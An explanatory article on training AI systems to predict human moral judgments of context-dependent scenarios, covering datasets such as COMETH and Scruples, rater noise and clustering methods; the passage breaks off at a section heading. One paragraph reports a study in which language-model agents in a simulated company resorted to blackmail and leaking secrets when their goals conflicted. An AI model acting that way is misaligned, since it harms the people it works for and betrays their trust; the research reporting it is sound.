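# Training AI to predict human moral judgments of context-dependent scenarios, and testing how well the predictions generalise

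## The task and the terms it needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence and moral psychology train computer systems to predict how people will judge an act from a short written description of it. The circumstances matter as much as the act, because people often excuse an act in one situation and condemn it in another. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked people to respond to 300 such descriptions with blame, neutral or support. In one, a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night, and 17.6% of the answers were blame, 23.5% neutral and 58.8% support.

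The task is to predict that result from the text alone, without asking any raters. A system can predict either the most common answer, which here is support, or the full split of answers. The split is harder to predict but gives more information. A scenario that everyone supported would have the same most common answer as the farmer's, even though about four in ten raters did not support his. COMETH, the system that Morlat and colleagues built at Sorbonne University, estimates splits as an intermediate step, but its main score is based only on the most common answer.

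### Terms

The three shares of raters who answered blame, neutral and support form the scenario's *judgment distribution*. The *majority label* is the answer that the most raters chose, even if fewer than half chose it. The panels are small. The farmer's shares fit 3, 4 and 10 raters out of 17 (3/17 = 17.6%, 4/17 = 23.5%, 10/17 = 58.8%). This count is inferred from the published percentages, and it is consistent with a survey of 101 people in six groups (101/6 ≈ 16.8).

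A *core action* is the type of act a scenario describes, apart from its circumstances. COMETH covers six: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and taking part in an illegal protest. A *moral context*, in COMETH, is a group of scenarios that share a core action and drew similar distributions of judgments, although most people would take "context" to mean the circumstances themselves. The farmer's scenario went into a moral context with an average split of 8.1% blame, 33.2% neutral and 58.7% support because of how people judged it, not because of its circumstances. COMETH represents circumstances separately as *contextual features*, which are yes-or-no descriptions such as "the patient consented" or, for the farmer, "late at night".

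The *alignment rate* is the share of scenarios for which the predicted label equals the majority label. For $N$ scenarios, with $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted label of scenario $i$ and $y_i$ its majority label,

$$\text{alignment rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Thirty matches in 50 scenarios make 0.60. Morlat and colleagues also use the name for a check on their groups, the share of scenarios whose leading answer fits the overall distribution of their group. That second figure can be high even if the system is poor at placing new scenarios.

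A *held-out scenario* is one that researchers use only for testing. It usually comes from the same collection as the training scenarios. *Transfer* means correct prediction on cases that differ in kind from the training cases, such as those involving a core action or a population that the training data lacked. A fresh panel of raters would not repeat every majority label, so any score against those labels has a *noise ceiling*, the best result that any predictor could reach. If four of the farmer's ten supporters had answered neutral instead, his label would have changed to neutral, by eight votes to six, even though the text given to a predictor would have been the same.

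### Language models, embeddings and cross-validation

A language model is a function that assigns a probability to a sequence of words. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, break that probability into steps, each conditional on the words before it:

$$P(\text{the cat sat}) = P(\text{the}) \times P(\text{cat} \mid \text{the}) \times P(\text{sat} \mid \text{the cat}).$$

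A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is, and gives "the cat sat" a far higher probability than "sat cat the". Engineers train a large model on a huge body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Further training makes it respond to requests, so a researcher can give it the farmer's scenario and ask for a one-word answer of "support", "blame" or "neutral". Doing this without training the model on the ratings is called *direct prompting*. In *fine-tuning*, researchers instead continue the training on rated scenarios so that the model's answers move toward the raters' answers. A directly prompted model's answer depends on what its general training happened to contain about similar acts.

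A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a piece of text. A trained network gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. For example, "coffee" and "tea" have similar embeddings because both occur near "drink" and "brew". The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}/(\|\mathbf{a}\|\|\mathbf{b}\|)$, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Newer networks process the whole sentence, so "bank" gets one embedding beside "money" and another beside "river", and they can also produce a single embedding for a full sentence. This is useful for moral scenarios because "to inject lethal drugs" and "to perform euthanasia" should have similar embeddings even though they share no important word. But people may judge sentences with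 similar meanings differently. A sentence about a farmer shooting a man who is aiming a rifle at him would probably have an embedding close to that of a sentence about a farmer shooting a lost walker, but few people would judge the two alike.

Cross-validation is a way of testing a predictor when data are scarce. A predictor can score well on its training cases by fitting their accidental quirks, so it needs to be tested on unseen cases, but a large test set would leave too few scenarios to learn from. COMETH has 50 scenarios per core action. Morlat and colleagues divide them into 25 pairs, train on 48 scenarios, predict the remaining two, and repeat until every scenario has been tested once. Each held-out pair has the same core action as the 48 training scenarios, and the raters come from the same survey. A good cross-validation score is therefore evidence about new scenarios of a familiar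 type, but only weak evidence of transfer.

### What people judge, what is right, and what a system would do

The training data are ratings, so they directly show only what some people think of an act such as the farmer's. Whether he was right to shoot and what an AI system would do if it were guarding the barn are separate questions.

Descriptive ethics is the study of what people believe to be right or wrong, and normative (or prescriptive) ethics is the study of what is right or wrong. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people about jumping queues and classed their own work as descriptive. Moving from "most raters supported the farmer" to "the farmer was entitled to shoot" requires a further premise, for instance that wide agreement among thoughtful people is good evidence of what is right. Philosophers would disagree about that premise,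 and the ratings cannot settle it, but both sides can accept the same prediction of how raters will answer.

The line between describing moral judgments and making them is easy to blur in practice. Delphi is a model trained on a very large collection of moral judgments, which according to van Duijn and colleagues came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. They report that criticism of Delphi was strongest because it was presented as a future source of moral judgment rather than a summary of what those workers thought. A descriptive claim needs a specified population, because "people judge" usually means that a few dozen people in one or two countries do.

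The gap between judging and acting is at least as wide. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models worked as agents inside a simulated company, with access to email and confidential files. When their goals conflicted with the company's, models from every developer in the test sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets, although they did well on ordinary tests of safety and judgment. COMETH's data are even further from action, because its raters judged what somebody else had done and never said what they would have done themselves. People may well be stricter in one role than in the other. A model that matches human verdicts may also still lack moral competence, which means reaching a verdict for reasons that bear on it.

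### One act, two verdicts

People judge the same type of act differently depending on the circumstances, so a lookup table with one entry for each type, such as stealing or lying, can't predict their judgments. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) shows this with cases of cutting in line. Of 86 people asked, 4.65% said that a person whose flight leaves in three hours may skip to the front. Of 86 asked about a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar and wants to order without waiting, 88.37% said yes. These percentages correspond to 4 and 76 people.

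No single obvious circumstance, such as the delay to everyone else, explains the exceptions either. Awad and colleagues give the example of a deli where a customer may usually go to the front of the line for a glass of tap water but probably not for a soda, even if both take equally long to serve. They suggest that people weigh outcomes and also ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. A predictor that had learned to consider only the length of the delay would wrongly treat the soda like the water.

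The effect of context can also be modest. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) observe that a law-abiding person who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. They surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule. In the plain versions, participants chose to break the rule about 57% of the time. This rose to 65% when the text stated the good consequences, 67% when it described suffering vividly, and 69% when the person affected was someone close. These shifts of 8 to 12 points are far smaller than the shift in the queue example, probably in large part because the designs differ. Sauter and Schirmer kept the physical stakes fixed and started from dilemmas that already divided people, whereas the diabetic customer has a different reason for cutting in.

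In an earlier study, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no questions about actions and found that added words changed the answers significantly. This is weaker evidence about context than it looks, because some of the pairs were like "kill" and "kill time". Killing time is not a kind of killing, so part of the result concerns the meaning of a phrase and has little to do with the circumstances of an act.

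### From hand-written rules to rated scenarios

Jin and colleagues trace computational ethics, the effort to build systems that make human-like moral judgments, back to logic programming, with examples from 2007 and 2015. These early programs derived a verdict on each case from facts and rules that a researcher wrote by hand, rather than learning from ratings. The researcher had to foresee every relevant circumstance and exception.

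Around 2020, researchers turned to fine-tuning language models on large collections of everyday norms and judgments, many of them from crowd workers. The ETHICS benchmark had about 130,000 examples. Delphi followed in 2021 with a training set of 1.7 million, the Commonsense Norm Bank. Researchers hoped that, with enough examples, the training data might include most of the norms that people hold. Jin and colleagues report that models of this generation scored roughly 70 to 85% on test data, but they expected the approach to struggle with completely novel cases. Their own test set instead covers only three rules, with many variations on each, in 148 short scenarios.

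Work in 2025 and 2026 has continued in that direction. COMETH has only 300 scenarios, compared with 1.7 million entries in the Norm Bank, but a panel of raters judged each one, and the data preserve their disagreement. Sauter and Schirmer built 302 dilemmas with matched variations to test whether a change of circumstances affects language models' judgments as it affects people's. Both collections are better suited to testing whether a predictor has learned why a verdict changes than to covering everyday morality, which neither comes close to doing.

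### What a predictor could be for

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, are interested in predicting moral judgments because human objectives are hard to write down in full. A system that could predict how people would judge a proposed act might substitute for a full specification in at least three roles.

One use for a predictor of moral judgments is as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a framework called AJAR, in which several judging agents each compute a reward for one moral value and the learner updates on the combined reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a "moral judge" that corrects the agent when it violates an obligation,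 and notes that a human could fill this role. Neither paper uses a judge trained on survey ratings, but a trained predictor could do the same job and deliver far more verdicts than a human panel has time for.

Schramowski and colleagues have given a small demonstration of the filter role. They derived a moral score for phrases from the embeddings of the language model BERT and used it to steer another model, GPT-2, away from toxic text. They were much warier of the third role, adviser, writing that such models offer no view on what is actually right or wrong and should not give actual advice.

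In all three roles, the predictor will face cases unlike its training data. A system trained to maximise the predictor's reward will try acts that no survey writer thought of, and if the predictor wrongly rates one as acceptable, training will reinforce it. A filter has to process whatever text it receives. People mostly seek advice about cases that puzzle them, and those are unlikely to be the cases with a clear majority in a survey. Awad and colleagues point out that hand-written rules also fail on unusual cases, because a rule can be too general. A system that learns from examples fails when a justified exception looks very different from anything in its training set, and its score on held-out examples from the same collection does little to reveal this weakness.

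## Writing the scenarios and collecting the ratings

To train a predictor of moral judgments, researchers need scenarios in which the circumstances make a difference, and people to judge them. Morlat and colleagues wrote COMETH's scenarios partly with a language model and partly by hand, starting from an older collection called MoralChoice. Other groups have taken real conflicts from the internet.

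### Where the scenarios come from

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, built MoralChoice to find out which moral preferences 28 language models express. Each scenario has a short context and two possible actions, all written in the first person. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is plainly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting him. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, there are objections to both actions. For example, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can assist or refuse.

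The collection follows ten rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert considered central to common morality. Five forbid harm: do not kill, cause pain, disable, or deprive anyone of freedom or pleasure. The other five protect trust: do not deceive, cheat, break your promises or break the law, and do your duty. A writer can build a story around a violation of any of these rules. Scherrer and his co-workers wrote 100 ambiguous dilemmas by hand, ten for each rule. They then had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 2,000 more, showing it five examples at a time. After they removed duplicates and incoherent stories, 680 remained.

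This method costs little, and the researchers know which rule each story is about. But a model that imitates a hundred examples mostly produces more of the same kind, and Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ensure a variety of professions and settings. They also note that real moral situations can be more convoluted. The ambiguity is also largely the writers' assumption. For the low-ambiguity entries, three paid annotators checked whether one action was clearly preferable. For the high-ambiguity entries, annotators labelled which rules the actions broke but did not vote on which action was better. MoralChoice could therefore supply COMETH with dilemmas but not with human verdicts on them.

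Morlat and colleagues kept only dilemmas in which one of the two actions violated exactly one of Gert's rules, so that a verdict would not depend on several rules at once. To keep the survey short, they used three rules: do not kill, do not deceive and do not break the law. They drew two dilemmas at random for each rule and had GPT-4 state the central act of each in general terms. For example, one dilemma concerned a doctor treating a patient who could no longer speak and whose family wanted the suffering to end. GPT-4 reduced this to performing euthanasia on someone who cannot express consent. The researchers then produced variants of each act, aiming for a range of expected judgments. They did this by prompting GPT-4 with examples, rewriting its output and adding changes of their own.

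The result was 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six core actions. The appendix also mentions ten variants per action and 60 scenarios in total, which are probably figures left over from an earlier version. The core actions are somewhat broader than their names suggest. "Euthanasia", for example, includes letting a patient die by omission, which many people judge differently from giving a lethal injection.

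A study of context needs fifty versions of one type of act, which MoralChoice does not have. COMETH has them, but they usually differ in several ways at once. In one theft, a father takes food for his starving children, and in another, a soldier takes rations from enemy camps to feed his platoon. If raters judge one theft less harshly than the other, the reason could be the war, the victim or the children. Contextual MoralChoice, a later dataset, instead makes controlled changes to its dilemmas.

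Another drawback of writing scenarios for a study is that the writers include mainly the facts they already think relevant. The COMETH researchers assigned contextual features by hand as they wrote, so their texts contain little else. Judgments of such texts are easier to predict than judgments of a story in which the important fact appears only in the third paragraph.

Real stories are of the second kind. For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. In one, a man closed his door on a salesperson before the salesperson could speak. His friend thought this was rude, but all seven people who voted said the salesperson was in the wrong. The anecdotes average about 410 words or pieces of words (13,460,629 / 32,766), whereas a COMETH scenario can be a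 single sentence.

Lourie and his co-authors wanted real anecdotes because fiction tends to misrepresent the situations that people meet, and because paid writers leave patterns in their texts that a model can exploit without understanding the story. Using real anecdotes meant giving up control over the scenarios. The narrator is a party to the dispute and chooses which facts to report, and nobody varies the circumstances while keeping the act the same. The topics are whatever people post about, often family, partners and friends, so a researcher who needs fifty cases of euthanasia is unlikely to find them on a forum of this kind.

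The votes are also less uniform than survey answers. Lourie and colleagues extracted them from comments by searching for the forum's abbreviations. They counted only direct replies to the original post to make the votes more independent, but a commenter could still read other people's verdicts before giving one. They also recovered the first version of each post, since posters often edit their stories after reading the replies. The median anecdote has eight votes, but the mean is about 19 (626,714 / 32,766) because a few popular posts attracted thousands. The more recent Moral Dilemma Dataset also relies on real conflicts.

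COMETH's written scenarios seem the better choice for a first test of whether a predictor can learn how circumstances affect moral judgments, because the researchers know what they varied. They are weaker evidence about how the predictor would handle a complaint that someone wrote in anger.

### Judging what somebody else has done

In MoralChoice, the question is what "I" should do. Morlat and colleagues rewrote the scenarios so that a third party has already acted, because they wanted to study moral judgment rather than moral decision-making. People who are asked what they would do have to predict their own behaviour, and may favour a flattering answer. This is less of a problem when they judge a stranger's act. The change also suits the answer options, since it makes little sense to blame someone for something they haven't done.

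It also removes the second option. In MoralChoice, a respondent who picks one action may only mean that the other is worse. A COMETH rater judges one act by itself and has to imagine the alternatives. One rater may assume the father could have gone to a food bank, while another assumes every food bank was closed. Their disagreement would then be partly about facts the scenario left out.

The survey's wording is also somewhat ambiguous. Participants rated the "moral permissibility" of the act by choosing Blame, Neutral or Support, which is a different scale. Someone can think the father's theft was wrong without blaming him, or think a lie is permissible without supporting it. The answers therefore measure attitudes toward an act more than whether raters think it is allowed. A filter or adviser would also need verdicts on acts that nobody has performed yet, which the survey did not collect.

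### The COMETH survey

The 101 participants worked online in six groups. Each group had its own 50 scenarios, shown in random order, with eight or nine for each of the six core actions. Participants were told that there were no right or wrong answers. If everyone finished, the survey produced 101 × 50 = 5,050 answers, or about 17 per scenario.

Participants could read the scenarios in English or French. Forty-four were Spanish, 35 were French and 22 were from elsewhere. Most of the Spanish participants were presumably reading in a second language. Morlat and colleagues report 48 women in the main text but 36 in the appendix. The mean ages also differ (35.2 and 34.84), so the figures may come from two versions of the sample rather than a single typing error. The sample was small and not obviously representative of either Spain or France.

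Each participant rated scenarios from only one group, so a difference in ratings between two thefts from different groups may partly reflect differences between the raters, not just the circumstances. If one group contained several unusually strict people, all 50 of its scenarios would be rated too harshly, and having the same people rate more scenarios would not correct this. Giving each participant a separate random selection of 50 of the 300 scenarios would have required no more work and would have spread the strict raters across the whole collection.

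### What a neutral answer can mean

The survey's "neutral" answer did not distinguish between different reasons for choosing it. Four of the 17 or so people who judged the farmer with the gun answered "neutral". They may have seen nothing to praise or condemn, been torn between a man's right to protect his property and a stranger's life, or been unsure because they couldn't tell from the text whether the stranger was armed.

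The forum's users have more options. They can vote that the author, the other person, everybody or nobody is wrong, or that they need more information. In a sample of the Scruples data, 8.9% of votes were for "nobody" and 2.1% for "more information", so some people do distinguish between the two when they can. The second figure may be low only because long anecdotes include most of the details voters need. One-sentence scenarios leave out many more, so the share of unsure raters could well be higher there.

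These meanings call for different responses from a system that relies on people's judgment. If people are indifferent to an act, the system can go ahead. If they are torn, it probably should not go ahead without asking someone, and if they lack information, it should find out more first. COMETH codes blame as −1, neutral as 0 and support as 1. Placing neutral halfway between the other two is reasonable for a rater who is torn but odd for one who could not tell what had happened. A follow-up question to everyone who chose neutral would have separated the cases, but it would have made the survey longer.

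The average rating doesn't show how much raters disagree. It is 0 if half of them blame an act and half support it, and also 0 if all of them are neutral. The judgment distribution distinguishes these cases, which is one reason to record all three shares.

### How far a panel of 17 can be wrong

A panel of 17 is small, so another 17 people would give somewhat different shares. The following calculations use published figures but are not in the COMETH paper. They treat the raters as independent random draws from one population.

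For a share $p$ measured on $n$ raters, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation from the population's true share, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Of the 17 panel members, 58.8% supported the farmer, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.588 \times 0.412 / 17} \approx 0.12$. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 35% to 82%. The panel therefore shows that a good deal of the population supports the farmer, but not that a majority does, because the interval includes values below 50%.

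The alignment rate depends only on which answer comes first, so the more relevant question is how often a panel gets the order right. Suppose that the true split for some scenario is 45% support, 20% neutral and 35% blame. Count each supporter as +1, each blamer as −1 and each neutral rater as 0. The mean score is then 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10, and support is ahead of blame whenever the panel's average is above zero. The variance of one rater's score is

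$$0.45 + 0.35 - 0.10^2 = 0.79,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 0.889. For 17 raters the standard error of the average is $0.889/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.216$. The true lead of 0.10 is only 0.46 standard errors above zero, and under a normal approximation the panel puts support ahead about 68% of the time. For 170 raters the standard error falls to 0.068, the lead is 1.47 standard errors, and the figure rises to about 93%. Reaching 95% would take about 214 raters.

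The normal approximation splits ties equally between the two sides. With 17 raters, about one panel in ten would tie, so support would be ahead in roughly 63% of panels and behind in 27%. Neutral would be the single most common rating in about 3%.

This is a close case. If the true split were 80% support and 10% for each of the other answers, a panel of 17 would almost never get the label wrong. But the COMETH researchers started from dilemmas intended to be ambiguous, so their collection probably contains a fair number of close cases.

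With the same 5,050 answers, larger panels would have meant fewer scenarios. The researchers could have asked about 168 people to judge each of 30 scenarios, five per core action. The labels would have been far more reliable, but a system would have had too few scenarios to learn much from. Many scenarios with noisy ratings are probably better for training, since errors in individual scenarios partly cancel out when a system looks for a pattern across all of them. A smaller set with large panels would help with testing, and a research group could collect both.

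### The noise ceiling

If a panel of 17 returns the wrong label for a close scenario about a third of the time, even someone who knew the true split exactly would lose points there. Write $q_i(k)$ for the probability that a fresh panel gives scenario $i$ the majority label $k$. A predictor has to choose a label before the panel votes. If it chooses $\hat{y}_i$, its expected score on that scenario is $q_i(\hat{y}_i)$, and it does best by choosing the label with the highest probability. The noise ceiling for $N$ scenarios is therefore

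$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k q_i(k).$$

For the 45/20/35 scenario, the largest $q$ is about two thirds, slightly less than 68% because neutral occasionally comes first. If half the scenarios in a collection were like this and every panel agreed on the other half, the ceiling would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.83. A predictor could exceed this by luck on one set of panels, but not on average.

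The limit may be slightly higher in COMETH than this formula suggests, because the same 101 people rated both the training and test scenarios. A predictor could in principle learn these people's peculiarities, which would help it predict their labels but not those of a new panel.

The true splits are unknown, and using the observed shares in their place tends to make the ceiling too high. When one answer clearly wins among 17 raters, chance has often inflated its lead. The effect is worst for small panels. With a single rater, one answer always gets a share of 100%, which would give a ceiling of 1.

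Lourie and colleagues developed a better estimate for the forum votes, called BEST. It estimates the score of an imaginary oracle that knows the true split of opinion on every anecdote but not the votes people happened to cast. They calculate it as follows.

1. They treat the votes $Y_i$ on anecdote $i$ as $N_i$ independent draws from an unknown true split $p_i$.
2. They assume that the true splits follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over sets of shares that sum to one. It has one parameter $\alpha_k$ for each possible answer, and they choose the parameters that make the votes on the whole collection most probable. If most anecdotes divide the forum, the fitted distribution will reflect that.
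3. For each anecdote they combine this starting distribution with the actual votes. The result is a range of plausible true splits, with the average share for answer $k$ equal to
$$\frac{\alpha_k + Y_{ik}}{\sum_j \alpha_j + N_i}.$$
4. They calculate how well the oracle would score for each plausible split, and average over the splits and the anecdotes.

BEST would learn the parameters from all the data, but to illustrate with the farmer's scenario, suppose each $\alpha_k$ is 1, which treats every possible split as equally likely beforehand. With 10 votes for support, 4 for neutral and 3 for blame, the estimated shares are 11/20 = 55%, 5/20 = 25% and 4/20 = 20%. Support has a smaller lead than in the raw votes, and the probability that it is really the most common answer in the population is about 92%. An oracle that always names the population's most common answer would therefore match this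 panel's label with probability of about 0.92. Averaging this probability over all scenarios gives the estimated ceiling for the alignment rate.

Lourie and colleagues checked the method on simulated votes, where they knew the true splits. The estimate of the oracle's accuracy was off by 0.1% with votes like the forum's and by 1.1% with three annotators per example. The second result is encouraging for collections with panels as small as COMETH's.

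On the real anecdotes they used another measure, macro F1. It scores each of the five labels on how often the label is missed and how often it is wrongly applied, then averages the scores with equal weight, however rare the label. The estimated ceiling on the test set was 0.707. The human score was only 0.490, because a person who gives an honest opinion does not necessarily give the most popular one. On a simpler task, choosing the less ethical of two short actions, the ceiling was 0.846 and the human score 0.804. These ceilings do not apply to COMETH, which has different labels, panels and scenarios, but they show that 1.0 can be much too high a target and human performance too low.

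BEST also assumes that votes are independent. If early comments influence later ones, the votes on an anecdote agree more than separate opinions would, and the estimated ceiling is too high for predicting what people would have thought without reading each other's comments.

### Whether people repeat their own answers

Some of the variation in a panel's ratings arises because the same person can judge the same act differently on another day. The sampling calculations already include this variation, since they count each answer as one draw regardless of its cause. But researchers cannot measure how much this contributes from a single survey, and COMETH's participants judged each scenario only once.

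In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave six dilemmas to 288 people, nearly all of them British, and repeated the questions six to eight days later. In each dilemma, someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", with "Neither" as the midpoint. The researchers changed the characters' names to make people less likely to recognise the stories.

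On average, 49% of the ratings for a dilemma changed, by about two points. Many changed only in strength, but 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. This share ranged from 8% for a dilemma about killing a patient for his organs to 20% for one about gas. Another 5 or 6% of ratings moved onto the midpoint and about as many moved away from it, so neutral answers were not especially stable either. More than half of the participants (54%) reversed at least one of their six judgments, so the reversals did not come from just a few careless people.

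These were hard dilemmas, and the type of question could matter. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used both easy and hard cases. They asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, participants stuck to their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three uncontroversial comparisons, but departed from it 12 to 14% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six comparisons. The paper summarises the rate of departure for controversial cases in both studies as about 10 to 18%.

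The 14% from the sacrifice dilemmas and the 12 to 14% from the kidney cases measure different things. For the kidney cases, Boerstler's team compared each answer with the person's most frequent answer, not with the answer from the week before. A person who makes the usual choice with probability $s$ answers differently on two occasions with probability $2s(1-s)$. Averaging this over people, with the published mean of about 0.867 and standard deviation of about 0.14, gives 2 × (0.867 − 0.867² − 0.14²) ≈ 0.19. By this rough calculation, which is not in either paper, about one in five pairs of answers to a controversial kidney question would disagree.

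Carelessness does not seem to explain much of this. In the larger kidney study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a simple model to each participant, with a weight for every feature of the patients, and found that people's answers were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores.

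A changed answer might also be an improvement. Someone who has thought about euthanasia for a week may have found a good reason to judge it differently, and a predictor should then learn the later answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested for this by asking 241 of their participants for ratings a third time. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again, which one would not expect if they had reached a considered new view. Only 16% reported that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. This evidence is indirect, because people can forget why they changed their minds, but it suggests that most of the changes did not come from reflection.

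Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, are more cautious about dismissing the changes. They repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers to a repeated comparison varied 6 to 20% of the time, and varied more when the patients' advantages conflicted more. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they cared about. The researchers cannot tell which from the choices alone, and conclude that studies should also collect people's reasons.

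The researchers then trained a separate model on each person's answers to predict that same person's judgments. These models' error rates were up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their apparent weighting of features than for people who were stable in both. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on everyone's answers together. This reduced the gap to 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models for every type of participant.

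COMETH predicts the judgment of a panel, so some of the instability in individual ratings cancels out. If two raters move from support to blame and two others move from blame to support, the judgment distribution stays the same. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability only within individuals, so their figures do not show how often a panel's majority label would change. How often it changes depends on the margin. If a scenario divides its raters eight to seven, one rater answering differently on another day could change the label.

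## Grouping scenarios by how people judged them

Before making predictions, COMETH sorts its 300 scenarios by core action, using only the texts. It then divides each core action into moral contexts, using only the ratings. COMETH includes the first step because people can judge very different acts alike. If a comforting lie to a child and a case of euthanasia both drew 60% support, a system that used only the ratings would group them together.

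### Sorting the texts by core action

A language model first reduces each scenario to its central act. Morlat and colleagues tried three open models, Mistral (7 billion parameters), Llama (8 billion) and Qwen (80 billion), with five prompts each. In one scenario, a doctor performs euthanasia on a terminally ill adult. Llama shortened this to "performs euthanasia" when prompted for the main act, "to euthanize" when prompted for an infinitive, and "administer" when prompted for one word. A small network, MiniLM, then produces an embedding of each phrase.

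The last step is K-means, a standard way of grouping points. It starts with $k$ centres at random positions, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers set $k$ to six because they had written scenarios for six core actions.

They compared the result with the six intended groups of 50 using the adjusted Rand index. This is based on the share of scenario pairs that two groupings treat the same way, either together in both or apart in both. If that share is $R$ and chance alone would produce $E$, then

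$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R - E}{1 - E}.$$

The correction for chance is large here. Two unrelated groupings into six sets of 50 would agree on about 73% of all pairs, since most pairs belong apart anyway. The index is 0 for that level of agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Near the top of the scale, one misplaced scenario costs about 0.008, so an index of 0.90 means roughly a dozen stray scenarios out of 300. (These conversions are not in the paper.)

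With its best prompt, Qwen scored 0.90, Mistral 0.89 and Llama 0.79. But when the prompt asked for one word, Llama scored only 0.43 and Qwen 0.59, which is unsurprising if "administer" is a typical answer. The best prompt differed for each model, and the researchers could identify it only because they already knew the right groups. For the main-act prompt, which did best on average, the paper gives Mistral's score as 0.75 in one place and 0.83 in another.

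Morlat and colleagues also ran K-means on embeddings of the original scenarios, without any language model. This gave an index of 0.976, or about three stray scenarios, which was better than every version that used a language model. They explain that their scenarios are worded fairly uniformly, so the act is already easy to recognise in the raw text, and they expect that a more varied collection would need the shortening step. They have not shown this, but it is plausible, particularly for long anecdotes in which the act takes up one sentence out of thirty.

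The prompts' instruction to ignore motives and consequences may also have removed useful information, because two of the six core actions, lying to support someone and lying out of self-interest, differ mainly in motive. Merging these two completely would lower the index to about 0.82 even if all the other grouping were correct. The better prompts scored higher than that, so they must have preserved some information about motive.

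Outside a test like this one, nobody would know the number of core actions in advance, so the researchers tried choosing it with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. For the shortened texts, this gave between 7 and 14 groups, and the index fell to between 0.38 and 0.82. For the raw texts, it gave 12 groups and an index of 0.786. Most of the extra groups were subdivisions of a single core action rather than mixtures. This error is fairly harmless, although it leaves fewer scenarios in each group for the next stage.

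### Joining a context or starting a new one

The second stage, the Probabilistic Context Learner, takes the scenarios of one core action in sequence and compares the judgment distribution of each with the average distribution of each context formed so far. The design comes from reinforcement learning. *Model-switching in changing environments*, by Chartouny, Khamassi and Girard, describes an agent for tasks that change over time. The agent creates a new model when the task changes, reuses old models and merges models that have become similar. COMETH uses moral contexts in place of task models.

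The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution accounts for another. For a scenario with shares $P(r)$ and a context with average shares $Q(r)$, where $r$ runs over blame, neutral and support,

$$D_{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_{r} P(r)\,\log\frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A scenario joins the existing context from which it diverges least, if that divergence is below 0.12. Otherwise it starts a new context. A context's average weights all its scenarios equally, so adding one to a large context changes the average little.

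For the farmer who shot a stranger near his barn, the terms for blame, neutral and support, with natural logarithms, add up to

$$0.176\ln\frac{0.176}{0.081} + 0.235\ln\frac{0.235}{0.332} + 0.588\ln\frac{0.588}{0.587} \approx 0.1366 - 0.0812 + 0.0010 \approx 0.056.$$

This divergence is below 0.12, so the scenario joins the context. The published average is probably the final one, which would already include the farmer's ratings, so the divergence may have been slightly different when his scenario was grouped. Nearly all of the divergence comes from blame, which was about twice as common for the farmer as in his context.

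The divergence rises sharply when a scenario receives an answer that no scenario in the context has received before. COMETH adds 0.00001 to every share to avoid dividing by zero, but the ratio of the scenario's share to the context's share is still enormous. Suppose that everyone supported every scenario in some context, and that 16 of 17 raters support a new scenario while one blames the act. That one rater raises the divergence to about 0.45, nearly four times the threshold. If just 1% of the context's ratings were blame, the divergence would be only 0.057 and the scenario would join.

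### Merging contexts

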